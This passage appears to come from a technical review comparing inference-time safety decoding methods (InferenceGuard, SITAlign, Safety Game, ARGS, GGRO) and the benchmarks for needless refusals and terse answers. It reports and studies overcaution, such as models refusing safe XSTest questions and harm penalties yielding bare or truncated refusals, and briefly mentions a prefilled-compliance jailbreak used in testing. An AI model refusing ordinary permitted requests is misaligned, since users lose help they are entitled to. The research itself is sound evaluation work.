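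Using the same w for every method may also have favoured CD-Q. Its scores estimate the average reward over many possible endings, which varies less than the rewards of individual answers. If ARGS's scores for prefixes vary as much as its scores for finished answers, w = 2 gives weaker guidance with CD-Q than with ARGS, and CD-Q would damage the text less. Weaker guidance can't be the only difference, because CD-Q was also the most harmless of the three. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Mudgal and colleagues did in their own tests, would separate the effect of the scores' quality from that of the guidance's strength.

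## InferenceGuard, SITAlign and Safety Game: safety as a limit instead of a fixed penalty

LARA uses a limit on average cost to set a penalty λ, which the decoder then applies to every prompt, so the decoder favours the safer of two answers even when both are harmless. Three other methods apply a limit while the model writes or chooses an answer. InferenceGuard limits the total cost of each answer, SITAlign sets a minimum for expected harmlessness at each token, and Safety Game limits the average risk of the candidate answers to a prompt.

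The three-answer example shows how much the type of limit matters. The refusal again has a cost of −2, the plain answer 0 and the detailed answer 2, with w = 1.

| Rule | Refusal | Plain answer | Detailed answer | Mean cost | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 3% | 41% | 56% | 1.07 | 174 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 2 | 77% | 23% | 1% | −1.52 | 29 |
| Average cost at most 0 | 18% | 63% | 18% | 0 | 99 |
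| Cost of every answer at most 0 | 6% | 94% | 0% | −0.12 | 76 |
| Cost of every answer at most −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −2 | 12 |

Limiting every answer to a cost of 0 rules out the detailed answer and leaves the other two in the proportions that the reward alone would give them. Being safer than necessary doesn't make the refusal more likely, whereas under the fixed penalty it does. The limit on average cost lets refusals offset detailed answers that are probably harmful.

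### InferenceGuard: a budget for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a safety budget, which was 10 in their experiments. As the answer grows, the software subtracts the cost of each new token:

budget after the token = (budget before it − cost of the token) / γ

The discount factor γ was 0.999, so discounting has little effect over a short answer. An answer that finishes within its budget is scored only on its reward, while one that uses up the budget gets a very large penalty, whatever its reward.

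The best way to continue a prefix now depends on how much budget is left, so the prefix scorer, or critic, takes the remaining budget as input along with the language model's internal activations. The critic is a network with about 0.7 billion parameters and two outputs. One predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the budget, and the other predicts the final reward. The critic learns from answers that the reference model wrote without guidance.

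The method decodes much like blockwise Controlled Decoding but keeps several unfinished answers at once. It samples 128 blocks of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to 128 tokens in total. An unfinished candidate gets the full penalty if its predicted chance of staying within the budget is 50% or less. If no candidate passes, the method samples again and bans the tokens that failed candidates used at each position. This ban may explain the odd grammar of some sample answers.

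The claim that answers are safe "almost surely", or with probability approaching one, rests on a short proof. If the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, a decoder with any chance of writing an unsafe answer has an infinite expected penalty. A decoder whose expected penalty is finite therefore never writes an unsafe answer.

The proof assumes that a safe answer is always reachable and that the decoder finds the optimal solution. In practice, InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited number of samples. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, but Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe text negative scores. The proof counts an answer as safe if the cost model's total stays within the budget, so it doesn't cover the cost model's mistakes.

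Ji, Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety. The fixed-penalty methods used λ = 5.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: mean cost | Alpaca: within budget | Beaver: reward | Beaver: mean cost | Beaver: within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% |
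| ARGS, no penalty | 6.74 | 1.47 | 28.2% | 6.72 | −2.59 | 78.5% |
| ARGS, fixed penalty | 3.21 | −0.85 | 75.8% | 2.26 | −1.64 | 81.0% |
| Best-of-200, fixed penalty | 5.25 | −0.72 | 54.2% | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% |
| Best-of-200, budget | 7.51 | 0.67 | 60.1% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% |

Even with the critic, about one Alpaca answer in eleven exceeded the budget. The two versions of best-of-200 differ only in their selection rule, so they give the cleanest comparison between a limit and a fixed penalty. The fixed penalty gave a lower mean cost than the limit, but also lower rewards and fewer answers within the budget. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues explain that fixed-penalty methods are too cautious with answers that are already safe.

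But the comparison has a weakness, because the mean cost and the budget seem to measure different things. For unguided Alpaca, 70.5% of answers went over a budget of 10, yet the mean cost was 1.33. If both used the same measure, the remaining answers would need an average cost below −19. The mean probably comes from one score per finished answer, while the budget limits the sum of costs during generation. So the fixed penalty may have been reducing a different number from the one that decided whether an answer passed.

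### Does the budget reward stopping early?

If costs are never negative, the total can only grow as an answer gets longer, so stopping early helps keep it within the limit. But InferenceGuard gives no extra score for staying further below the limit, so it chooses a short answer only if the longer candidates exceed the limit or have lower rewards. The reference model also samples the end token at its usual rate, except when the software bans tokens after a failed round. The discount might add a slight preference for short answers. If it depends on an answer's actual length, a positive reward counts for 9% less after 128 tokens than after 32.

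Ji, Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor rewards of ARGS with a fixed penalty to most of its answers being "very short to avoid breaking the safety constraint". This is the most direct evidence so far that a harm penalty can make token-level guidance produce short answers, although the paper gives no mean lengths. On the paper's four sample prompts, the unguided models wrote 40 to 57 words, ARGS with the penalty wrote 11 to 31, and InferenceGuard wrote 41 to 49 without the critic and 30 to 43 with it.

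The ARGS samples are also barely coherent. When asked about selling counterfeit goods, ARGS wrote "There are several strategies to sell counterfeit goods legally that won't" and stopped. Such answers may stay within the budget mainly because they have so few tokens. On Beaver, ARGS with the penalty had a higher mean cost than the unguided model, but more of the ARGS answers were within the budget.

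Without a penalty, ARGS received slightly more reward here than the unguided model. Adding the penalty cut the reward by 3.5 points on Alpaca and 4.5 on Beaver. In Chittepu and colleagues' BeaverTails comparison, ARGS apparently lost helpfulness even without a penalty (λ = 0). The results at λ = 0 may differ because the strength of guidance differed. The formula printed here multiplies the reference model's term by 2.5, which is equivalent to w = 0.4 if that term is a log-probability, while the BeaverTails comparison used w = 2. The small gain without a penalty is weak evidence that the answers were better, because the reward model that guided ARGS also scored its answers.

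### SITAlign: a new multiplier for every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) is based on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The paper's method, SITAlign, maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harmlessness above a threshold.

To show that a threshold makes sense, the researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt from the model Zephyr-7B-β and scored them with a harmlessness reward model. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score further should make little difference to safety.

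For each token, the software does the following:

1. It draws 10 candidate tokens from the baseline model.
2. It completes the response after each candidate and scores the result for helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. It calculates a multiplier λ for harmlessness.
4. It draws the next token with probability proportional to p · exp((helpfulness + λ · harmlessness)/β).

A 128-token answer requires at least 1,280 completions. The right λ is the smallest that meets the threshold on average, as in LARA's calibration, but here it applies to a single token. If guidance by helpfulness alone meets the threshold, harmlessness has no influence on that token.

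Searching for λ at every token would be slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation with a closed-form solution. Suppose β = 1, the threshold is −12, and the candidates' harmlessness scores average −15 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores are normally distributed and we ignore helpfulness, λ should be the shortfall divided by the variance, or 3/9 = 0.33. But *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* drops a logarithm in its derivation, and its formula divides by the mean squared score instead of the variance. That gives 3/234, or 0.013, which would raise the average only to about −14.9. The result also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, SITAlign would often miss its threshold.

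The main experiment compared SITAlign with MOD (multi-objective decoding), which gives each objective a fixed weight. GPT-4 compared each method's answers on PKU-SafeRLHF with those of the baseline model, Zephyr-7B-β. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness, the share of comparisons it won or tied, was 22.3% higher than MOD's.

MOD did better on harmlessness, so part of SITAlign's gain may reflect a different balance between the two goals. Giving more weight to helpfulness would presumably have made MOD more helpful too. The safety requirement was also modest, because the researchers set the threshold to give a 50% win-tie rate for harmlessness. At that rate, GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers less harmless than the baseline's half of the time.

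*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens, so the cap would have hidden little of any difference in length, but the paper reports no mean lengths or refusal rates. In its one set of sample answers, the user asks about tools for dismembering a body. A model aligned only for harmlessness replies in 6 words, MOD refuses in 20, and SITAlign refuses in 69 and suggests consulting a funeral director or medical examiner.

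### Safety Game: a mixture of answers

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025; published at ICML 2026) chooses among finished answers, including a fallback that is usually a refusal, and needs no access to a model's weights or activations. The language model itself is asked whether each candidate answers the prompt well and whether it might be harmful. The log probabilities of "yes" to these two questions serve as the scores for helpfulness and risk. Some commercial interfaces don't reveal these probabilities, but a separate model can do the scoring instead.

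Subtracting the fallback's scores gives each candidate a helpfulness margin M and a risk margin Δ, so the fallback has zero for both. In the game, the software must commit to a probability π for each candidate without knowing whether the user is benign or malicious. With a benign user, the payoff is the average of M. With a malicious one, the software pays for average risk above a limit T. If the charge for excess risk is high enough, the problem becomes a linear program:

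maximise the sum of π · M, subject to the sum of π · Δ ≤ T

The software then draws one answer according to these probabilities, or returns the fallback if no mixture meets the limit. A second version replaces the hard limit with a penalty that rises smoothly around T.

The mixture can include an answer that would break the limit on its own. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% for the fallback, 50% for a detailed answer and 0.5% for a cautious one. The natural log of this chance is 2.3 higher for the detailed answer than for the fallback, and 2.3 lower for the cautious one. An even mixture of the detailed and cautious answers therefore meets a limit of T = 0, although its average chance of harm is about 25%, five times the fallback's. This mixture is optimal if the detailed answer has the higher helpfulness margin and the cautious one is more helpful than the fallback.

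The most relevant test used SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests with 16 existing answers each. Human annotators had marked which answers complied. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used risk scores from Llama-Guard, a separate safety classifier, and varied T. They had a language model rate how informative the chosen refusals were, from 1 for a flat refusal to 3 for one with useful information.

| Risk limit T | Average chance of a harmful answer | Safe answers chosen (of 440) | Refusal quality |
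|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9% | 436 | 1.98 |
| −5 | 1.1% | 436 | 2.01 |
| −2 | 15.5% | 419 | 2.11 |
| −1 | 27.2% | 365 | 2.06 |
| 0 | 39.7% | 262 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 50.3% | 170 | – |

At T = 0, the mixture should be no riskier than the fallback, but 40% of its probability went to harmful answers. Averaging logarithms could cause this, and so could errors by Llama-Guard, which agreed with the human labels on 75% of answers. At T = −2, 21 of the 440 chosen answers (5%) were harmful, but the average probability of a harmful answer was 15.5%. The count probably uses only the most likely answer in each mixture, so it misses harmful answers that are less likely.

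Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also compared Safety Game with a filter that discards candidates above a fixed risk and keeps the most helpful of the rest. They write that the filter chose at most 338 safe answers, 81 fewer than Safety Game at T = −2. But their table lists 392 for the strictest filter, which would reduce the gap to 27. That filter also had a lower average chance of harm, at 10.9%.

Across four benchmarks and five language models, Safety Game had the best score in 14 of 20 cases, including two ties. On SORRY-Bench with Llama-2-7B, which scored the answers itself, the chance of a harmful answer was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best competing method. With the small Llama-3.2-1B, it was 41.5%, higher than with any competing method. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to that model's unreliable risk scores.

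### How often the fallback appears

Safety Game has the clearest figures on refusals of ordinary requests. In a test with 50 harmless and 50 borderline prompts at T = −2, it returned the fallback 3 times, while best-of-N and a filter never did. On the harmless prompts, its win rate against reference answers was 93%, compared with 97% for best-of-N. Safety Game's answers had a lower estimated risk, 0.4% against 1.5%, but the prompts posed little danger. A limit of −2 requires an average risk score well below the fallback's, so it can affect the choice even between harmless answers.

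The fallback was much more common on TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions. Under the hard limit, the method returned it for 38% of questions with Llama-3.2-1B and 17% with Llama-3.1-8B. For the smaller model, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 51.4%. The smooth version never used the fallback and scored 43.7%, so refusing may account for much of the gain.

### Averages and tight limits

As with LARA, a limit on an average can miss rare harms. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the mean is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. SITAlign has this weakness too, because it averages over candidate tokens and possible endings. InferenceGuard avoids it in principle by limiting each answer, but it gives every violation the same penalty, so if every candidate exceeds the budget, nothing favours the least harmful one.

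Developers can guard against scoring errors by tightening the limit. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every risk score is within ε of the truth, lowering T by 2ε keeps the true average risk within the original limit. A less reliable scorer therefore needs a stricter limit, which leaves fewer useful answers to choose from.

Under a very strict limit, Safety Game also comes close to picking the safest candidate. On SORRY-Bench, its results at T = −5 were almost the same as picking the answer Llama-Guard rated safest, which gave 436 safe answers and a refusal quality of 1.99. In SITAlign's tests, raising the harmlessness threshold lowered the helpfulness win-tie rate, while the harmlessness rate rose slightly and then levelled off. Neither experiment measured length, but a strict limit could bring back one-line refusals for the same reason as a large fixed penalty.

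## How harm and helpfulness scores treat short answers

Most of the experiments so far reported harm or helpfulness scores but not response lengths. Whether these scores can reveal terse answers depends on how terseness affects each type.

Suppose a model is asked "How do I break into my neighbour's house?", which is harmful, and "How do I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to stop a program. It could give each question either a bare refusal ("Sorry, I can't help with that") or a full, safe answer. For the burglary question, the full answer declines, explains the legal consequences and suggests whom to call if the neighbour may be in danger. For the programming question, it gives the commands and warns about losing unsaved work. The table shows what we would expect from the way each instrument works, not measurements.

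| Instrument | Burglary: bare refusal | Burglary: full safe answer | Programming: bare refusal | Programming: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model | Low cost | Low cost | Low cost | Low cost, unless "kill" raises it |
| Helpfulness model | Low | Higher | Low | High |
| AI judge, harmlessness from 1 to 10 | High | High | High, unless unhelpfulness lowers it | High |
| AI judge, helpfulness from 1 to 10 | Low or middling | Higher | Very low | High |
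| Pairwise judge of overall quality | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| XSTest, a test of needless refusal | Refusal (correct) | Refusal (correct) | Refusal (wrong) | Compliance (correct) |

A cost model can't detect needless refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to stop a program, because they harm nobody. The length of a refusal may also have little effect on its score, if the model behaves like the AI judge in an earlier section, which gave refusals of 17 and 71 words almost the same harm score.

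A helpfulness model should score the full answers higher, but its scores may be unreliable on the programming question, because training on the provocative questions in BeaverTails gives a model few examples of ordinary requests. On the burglary question, it would probably score instructions for burglary above both safe answers.

A rating from 1 to 10 can reflect how terse an answer is, but reducing it to pass or fail discards that information. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose judging prompts Chittepu and colleagues reused, reports the share of answers with a harmlessness rating above five, or with a cost of zero or less. A bare refusal and a full safe answer both pass. The SafeDPO training rule has a similar problem. If labellers found an unsafe answer more helpful than a safe one, the rule reverses the pair, so a bare refusal ranks above a useful answer with one risky sentence.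 In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues write that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

A pairwise judge's verdict on the bare refusals depends on its instructions. The refusals should lose on overall quality, but they could tie or win under Quamar and colleagues' instruction to consider only harmlessness.

### Two gradings of the same answers

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers in their BeaverTails comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 1 to 10. These two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods and values of λ, while the scores from the learned reward and cost models had a correlation of 0.13.

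The two gradings also differ on the effect of the harm penalty. Best-of-20 became much safer by the learned models' scores as λ rose from 0 to 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings of it barely changed between λ = 0 and λ = 2.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge harmlessness and helpfulness into a single impression of how good an answer is, which would explain the flat ratings. If each rating were an even mix of the two qualities, a larger λ that raised harmlessness by two points and lowered helpfulness by two would change neither rating. If a bare refusal of the programming question deserved 10 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, it would get 5.5 for both. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the learned models for measuring the trade-off and GPT-4o-mini as a check on overall quality.

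But the learned grading models may also exaggerate the effect of λ, because they resemble the models that guided the decoding. The guiding models learned from BeaverTails, and the grading models come from the research group behind that dataset. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, by Ji, Hong and colleagues, describes another of the group's datasets as a sibling of BeaverTails. Chittepu and colleagues don't specify the graders' training data, but it probably overlaps with the guiding models' data. If the guiding and grading models both overrate a certain stock phrase, best-of-20 will pick answers that contain it and the graders will score them well, even though a judge without that bias would see little improvement.

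The low correlation doesn't show that the learned models are more accurate, since random errors in their scores would also lower it. Its precision is also unclear. If Chittepu and colleagues correlated average scores, the Llama comparison has only 15 data points, one for each combination of method and λ, and a 95% confidence interval for 0.13 would run from about −0.4 to 0.6. If they correlated scores for individual answers, the sampling error would be tiny. Part of the 0.73 correlation may be justified, because a responsible answer to a provocative question can be the most helpful one. Wachi and colleagues found that judges tend to rate safe answers to such questions as helpful.

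GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings rose with λ for the token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, so the ratings reflect at least some differences in harm. The merging explanation could still hold if those methods' answers were already so unhelpful that they could hardly become less helpful. Both explanations may be partly right. Human labels would help to distinguish between them, especially for prompts where changing λ changes the answer best-of-20 selects.

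ARGS and PARGS scored low on helpfulness in both gradings, so this result doesn't depend on the learned models alone. CD-Q scored much better when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, which makes its loss of helpfulness less certain. Neither grading shows whether the answers were short, because incoherent text would also score low on helpfulness.

### Counting needless refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures needless refusals directly, using 250 safe questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes the two. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the unsafe questions and fail all the safe ones.

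Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22% when used with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 16%. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models react too strongly to words such as "kill" and overlook the context.

XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so a two-word reply to a programming question gets the same label as a complete explanation. The length of a refusal doesn't affect its label either, although nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were one stock sentence and those of other models were often long.

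Labelling by hand is slow, so Röttger and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. One is string matching, which looks for opening phrases such as "I cannot", and the other uses GPT-4 to classify each response. The table shows refusal rates on the safe questions and lists full and partial refusals separately where the method distinguishes them.

| Model | Human labels: full + partial | String matching | GPT-4 labels: full + partial |
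|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% + 21.6% | 48.4% | 30.4% + 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 15.2% | 9.2% + 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2.0% | 13.2% | 6.4% + 0% |

String matching missed some of Llama 2's refusals and overcounted GPT-4's. It counted one helpful answer as a refusal because the answer began with sympathy for the death of a hamster. Bare refusals follow a formula, so string matching should catch most of them, but it can miss longer refusals with more varied wording. A decoding method that made refusals shorter but no more frequent could therefore appear to refuse more often.

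More recent refusal detectors use AI judges alongside or instead of string matching. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) immediately labels a response as a refusal if it has fewer than 30 characters and contains a refusal phrase. If refusal language appears alongside more than 200 characters of content, an AI judge decides. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that an AI judge worked better than keywords, but its judge also had to count empty or nonsensical output as a refusal. With token-level guidance, such a rule would misclassify damaged text as caution. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label the reasons models give for refusing, among other things, and the labels had moderate to high agreement with human ones. Such labels could separate bare refusals from those that give reasons.

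### Less harm without more refusals

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested ARGS and best-of-N on harmful requests and XSTest. They also introduced GGRO, a method that intervenes only where the language model is uncertain. GGRO monitors the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The model writes a segment until the entropy passes a threshold. GGRO then uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which opening token would raise that segment's reward most, and the model rewrites the segment from that token. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

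The harmful requests came from HEx-PHI, a dataset covering 11 categories of harm. To make refusing harder, Lin and Zhang added "Sure, I can help with that." to each request, a known way to get around safety training. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled the answers as harmful or not. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a general reward model and no separate harm penalty. The last column gives average ratings by the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 prompts from HH-RLHF.

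| Method | Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | Refusals of safe questions (XSTest) | Overall rating from 1 to 10 (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 |

All three guided methods gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer safe questions than the unguided model. ARGS refused only five fewer of the 250 safe questions, which could be chance, but it showed no sign of extra caution. Best-of-64 refused only one safe question. Many of GGRO's needless refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address.

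The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct benefited less. ARGS lowered the share of harmful answers from 67.8% to 64.8%, and best-of-64 lowered it to 65.9%. Refusals of safe questions stayed at 1.6% with ARGS and fell to 0.8% with best-of-64. Lin and Zhang used a weaker reward model for this test, which may partly explain the smaller gains.

These results differ from the BeaverTails comparison, in which responses were less helpful with ARGS than with no guidance. Lin and Zhang used a reward weight of 0.5 on the two safety tests and 1 on HH-RLHF, while the BeaverTails comparison used 2. That higher weight may have made the guidance too strong, but the reward models and reference models also differed. Lin and Zhang detected refusals by string matching and published no response lengths, so some of the XSTest answers counted as compliant may be only a few words long.

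### Caps and judging instructions

Lin and Zhang capped answers at 256 tokens on HEx-PHI and XSTest and at 128 on HH-RLHF, the same cap as in the original ARGS experiment. A cap hides shortening as well as lengthening. Suppose unguided answers would average 400 tokens and guided ones 150, each with a constant chance of stopping at each token. A cap of 128 tokens lowers these averages to 110 and 86, so a 63% reduction appears as 21%. A cap can also hide harm, because judges don't see what a longer answer would have explained after the cutoff.

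Under the judging instructions for HH-RLHF, Gemini should rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, but should not deduct marks when the length limit cuts an answer off. A complete 40-token answer can therefore lose marks for lack of detail, while one cut off at token 128 loses none for its missing ending. This is fair to methods whose answers reach the limit, but it favours long answers.

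The instruction may also lead a judge to excuse a fault of token-level guidance. If the reward makes the end token too likely, an answer can stop mid-sentence long before the length limit, as ARGS's reply about counterfeit goods did in Ji, Ramesh and colleagues' experiment. A judge that sees only the text may assume that the limit cut the answer off. Recording whether each answer ended with the end token or at the limit would remove this ambiguity.

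### Win rates adjusted for length

AI judges often prefer longer answers, so some benchmarks adjust for length. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is roughly the share of comparisons the model wins. For the length-controlled rate, a statistical model estimates how the judge's choices depend on the difference in length, then predicts what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Arena-Hard's style control works similarly but also adjusts for formatting, such as headings and lists.

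Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, report lengths alongside both kinds of win rate. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on different sets of prompts. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for the four versions trained entirely with a reward model.

| Training prompts | Median length (tokens) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
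|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 400 | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | 528 | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| Half maths, half chat | 665 | 68.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | 729 | 68.8% | 61.2% |

The adjustment lowered the win rates of the three versions with longer answers and slightly raised that of the version with the shortest answers. The half-maths, half-chat version lost 14 points, almost twice as many as the chat-only version, although its median answer was shorter. The two versions look equal on raw win rate, but the chat-only version leads by seven points after the adjustment.

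Length alone doesn't win comparisons. Before training, the model's median answer was 668 tokens long, but its length-controlled win rate was 4.3%. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained version won 79.4% of comparisons, against 64.2% for a version trained to get maths answers right. The chat-trained version's median answer was longer, at 970 tokens against 734. Style control lowered the win rates to 77.0% and 62.8%, so length and formatting accounted for only about one point of the 15-point gap.

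These adjustments correct a judge's preference for verbose answers, but they aren't designed to detect terse ones and can hide them. Suppose that a model's curt answers win 20% of comparisons, and that their shortness lowers their log-odds of winning by one. The adjusted win rate, which assumes no difference in length, would be about 40%, double the raw rate, while the user still gets the same curt answers. That adjustment is reasonable if the judge was only rewarding padding, but misleading if the missing text was useful. An adjusted rate well above the raw one suggests that a model's answers are shorter than the reference answers, but counting tokens is simpler and doesn't depend on the statistical model.

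The length adjustment is also harder to interpret for refusals, because a bare refusal differs from a full answer in content as well as length. When a statistical model predicts how the refusal would fare at 300 tokens, the prediction applies to a different answer.

### Separating brevity from safety

The distribution of response lengths for each method and each value of λ, including λ = 0, would help show whether a decoding method makes answers safer or mainly shorter. An average isn't enough. Before training, Yin and colleagues' model averaged 1,444 tokens on Arena-Hard with a median of only 613, because 26% of its answers reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. A mix of bare refusals and long answers could also have an ordinary mean. Reporting lengths separately for refusals and other answers, and for harmful and harmless prompts, would help.

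The refusal rate on harmless prompts would show whether the method refuses when it shouldn't. XSTest provides suitable questions, but they are short and written to look dangerous, so a test should also include ordinary requests. Incoherent output needs its own category. Rating the compliant answers for completeness would catch the terse ones that XSTest misses. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) rate safety and conciseness separately, using a judging prompt that they validated in a human study. A conciseness rating can't replace a completeness rating, because a bare refusal is also very concise.

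The third measurement compares harm between answers of the same length. In the invented example below, two guided methods each cut the overall share of harmful answers from 45.5% to 23%.

| Method | Share of short answers | Harmful among short answers | Harmful among long answers | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 10% | 5% | 50% | 45.5% |
| Guided, shorter answers | 60% | 5% | 50% | 23% |
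| Guided, safer answers | 10% | 5% | 25% | 23% |

One method only produces short answers more often, and its long answers are as harmful as before. The other keeps the same mix of lengths and halves the harm among long answers. An overall harm score from a cost model or judge doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

The comparison should use answers to the same prompts, because dangerous prompts may lead to both more refusals and more harmful long answers. It should also treat refusals separately, since the short answers may be mostly refusals under one method and brief explanations under another. Chittepu and colleagues could compare length and harm using the answers they have already generated, and would need new answers only for the test on harmless prompts.
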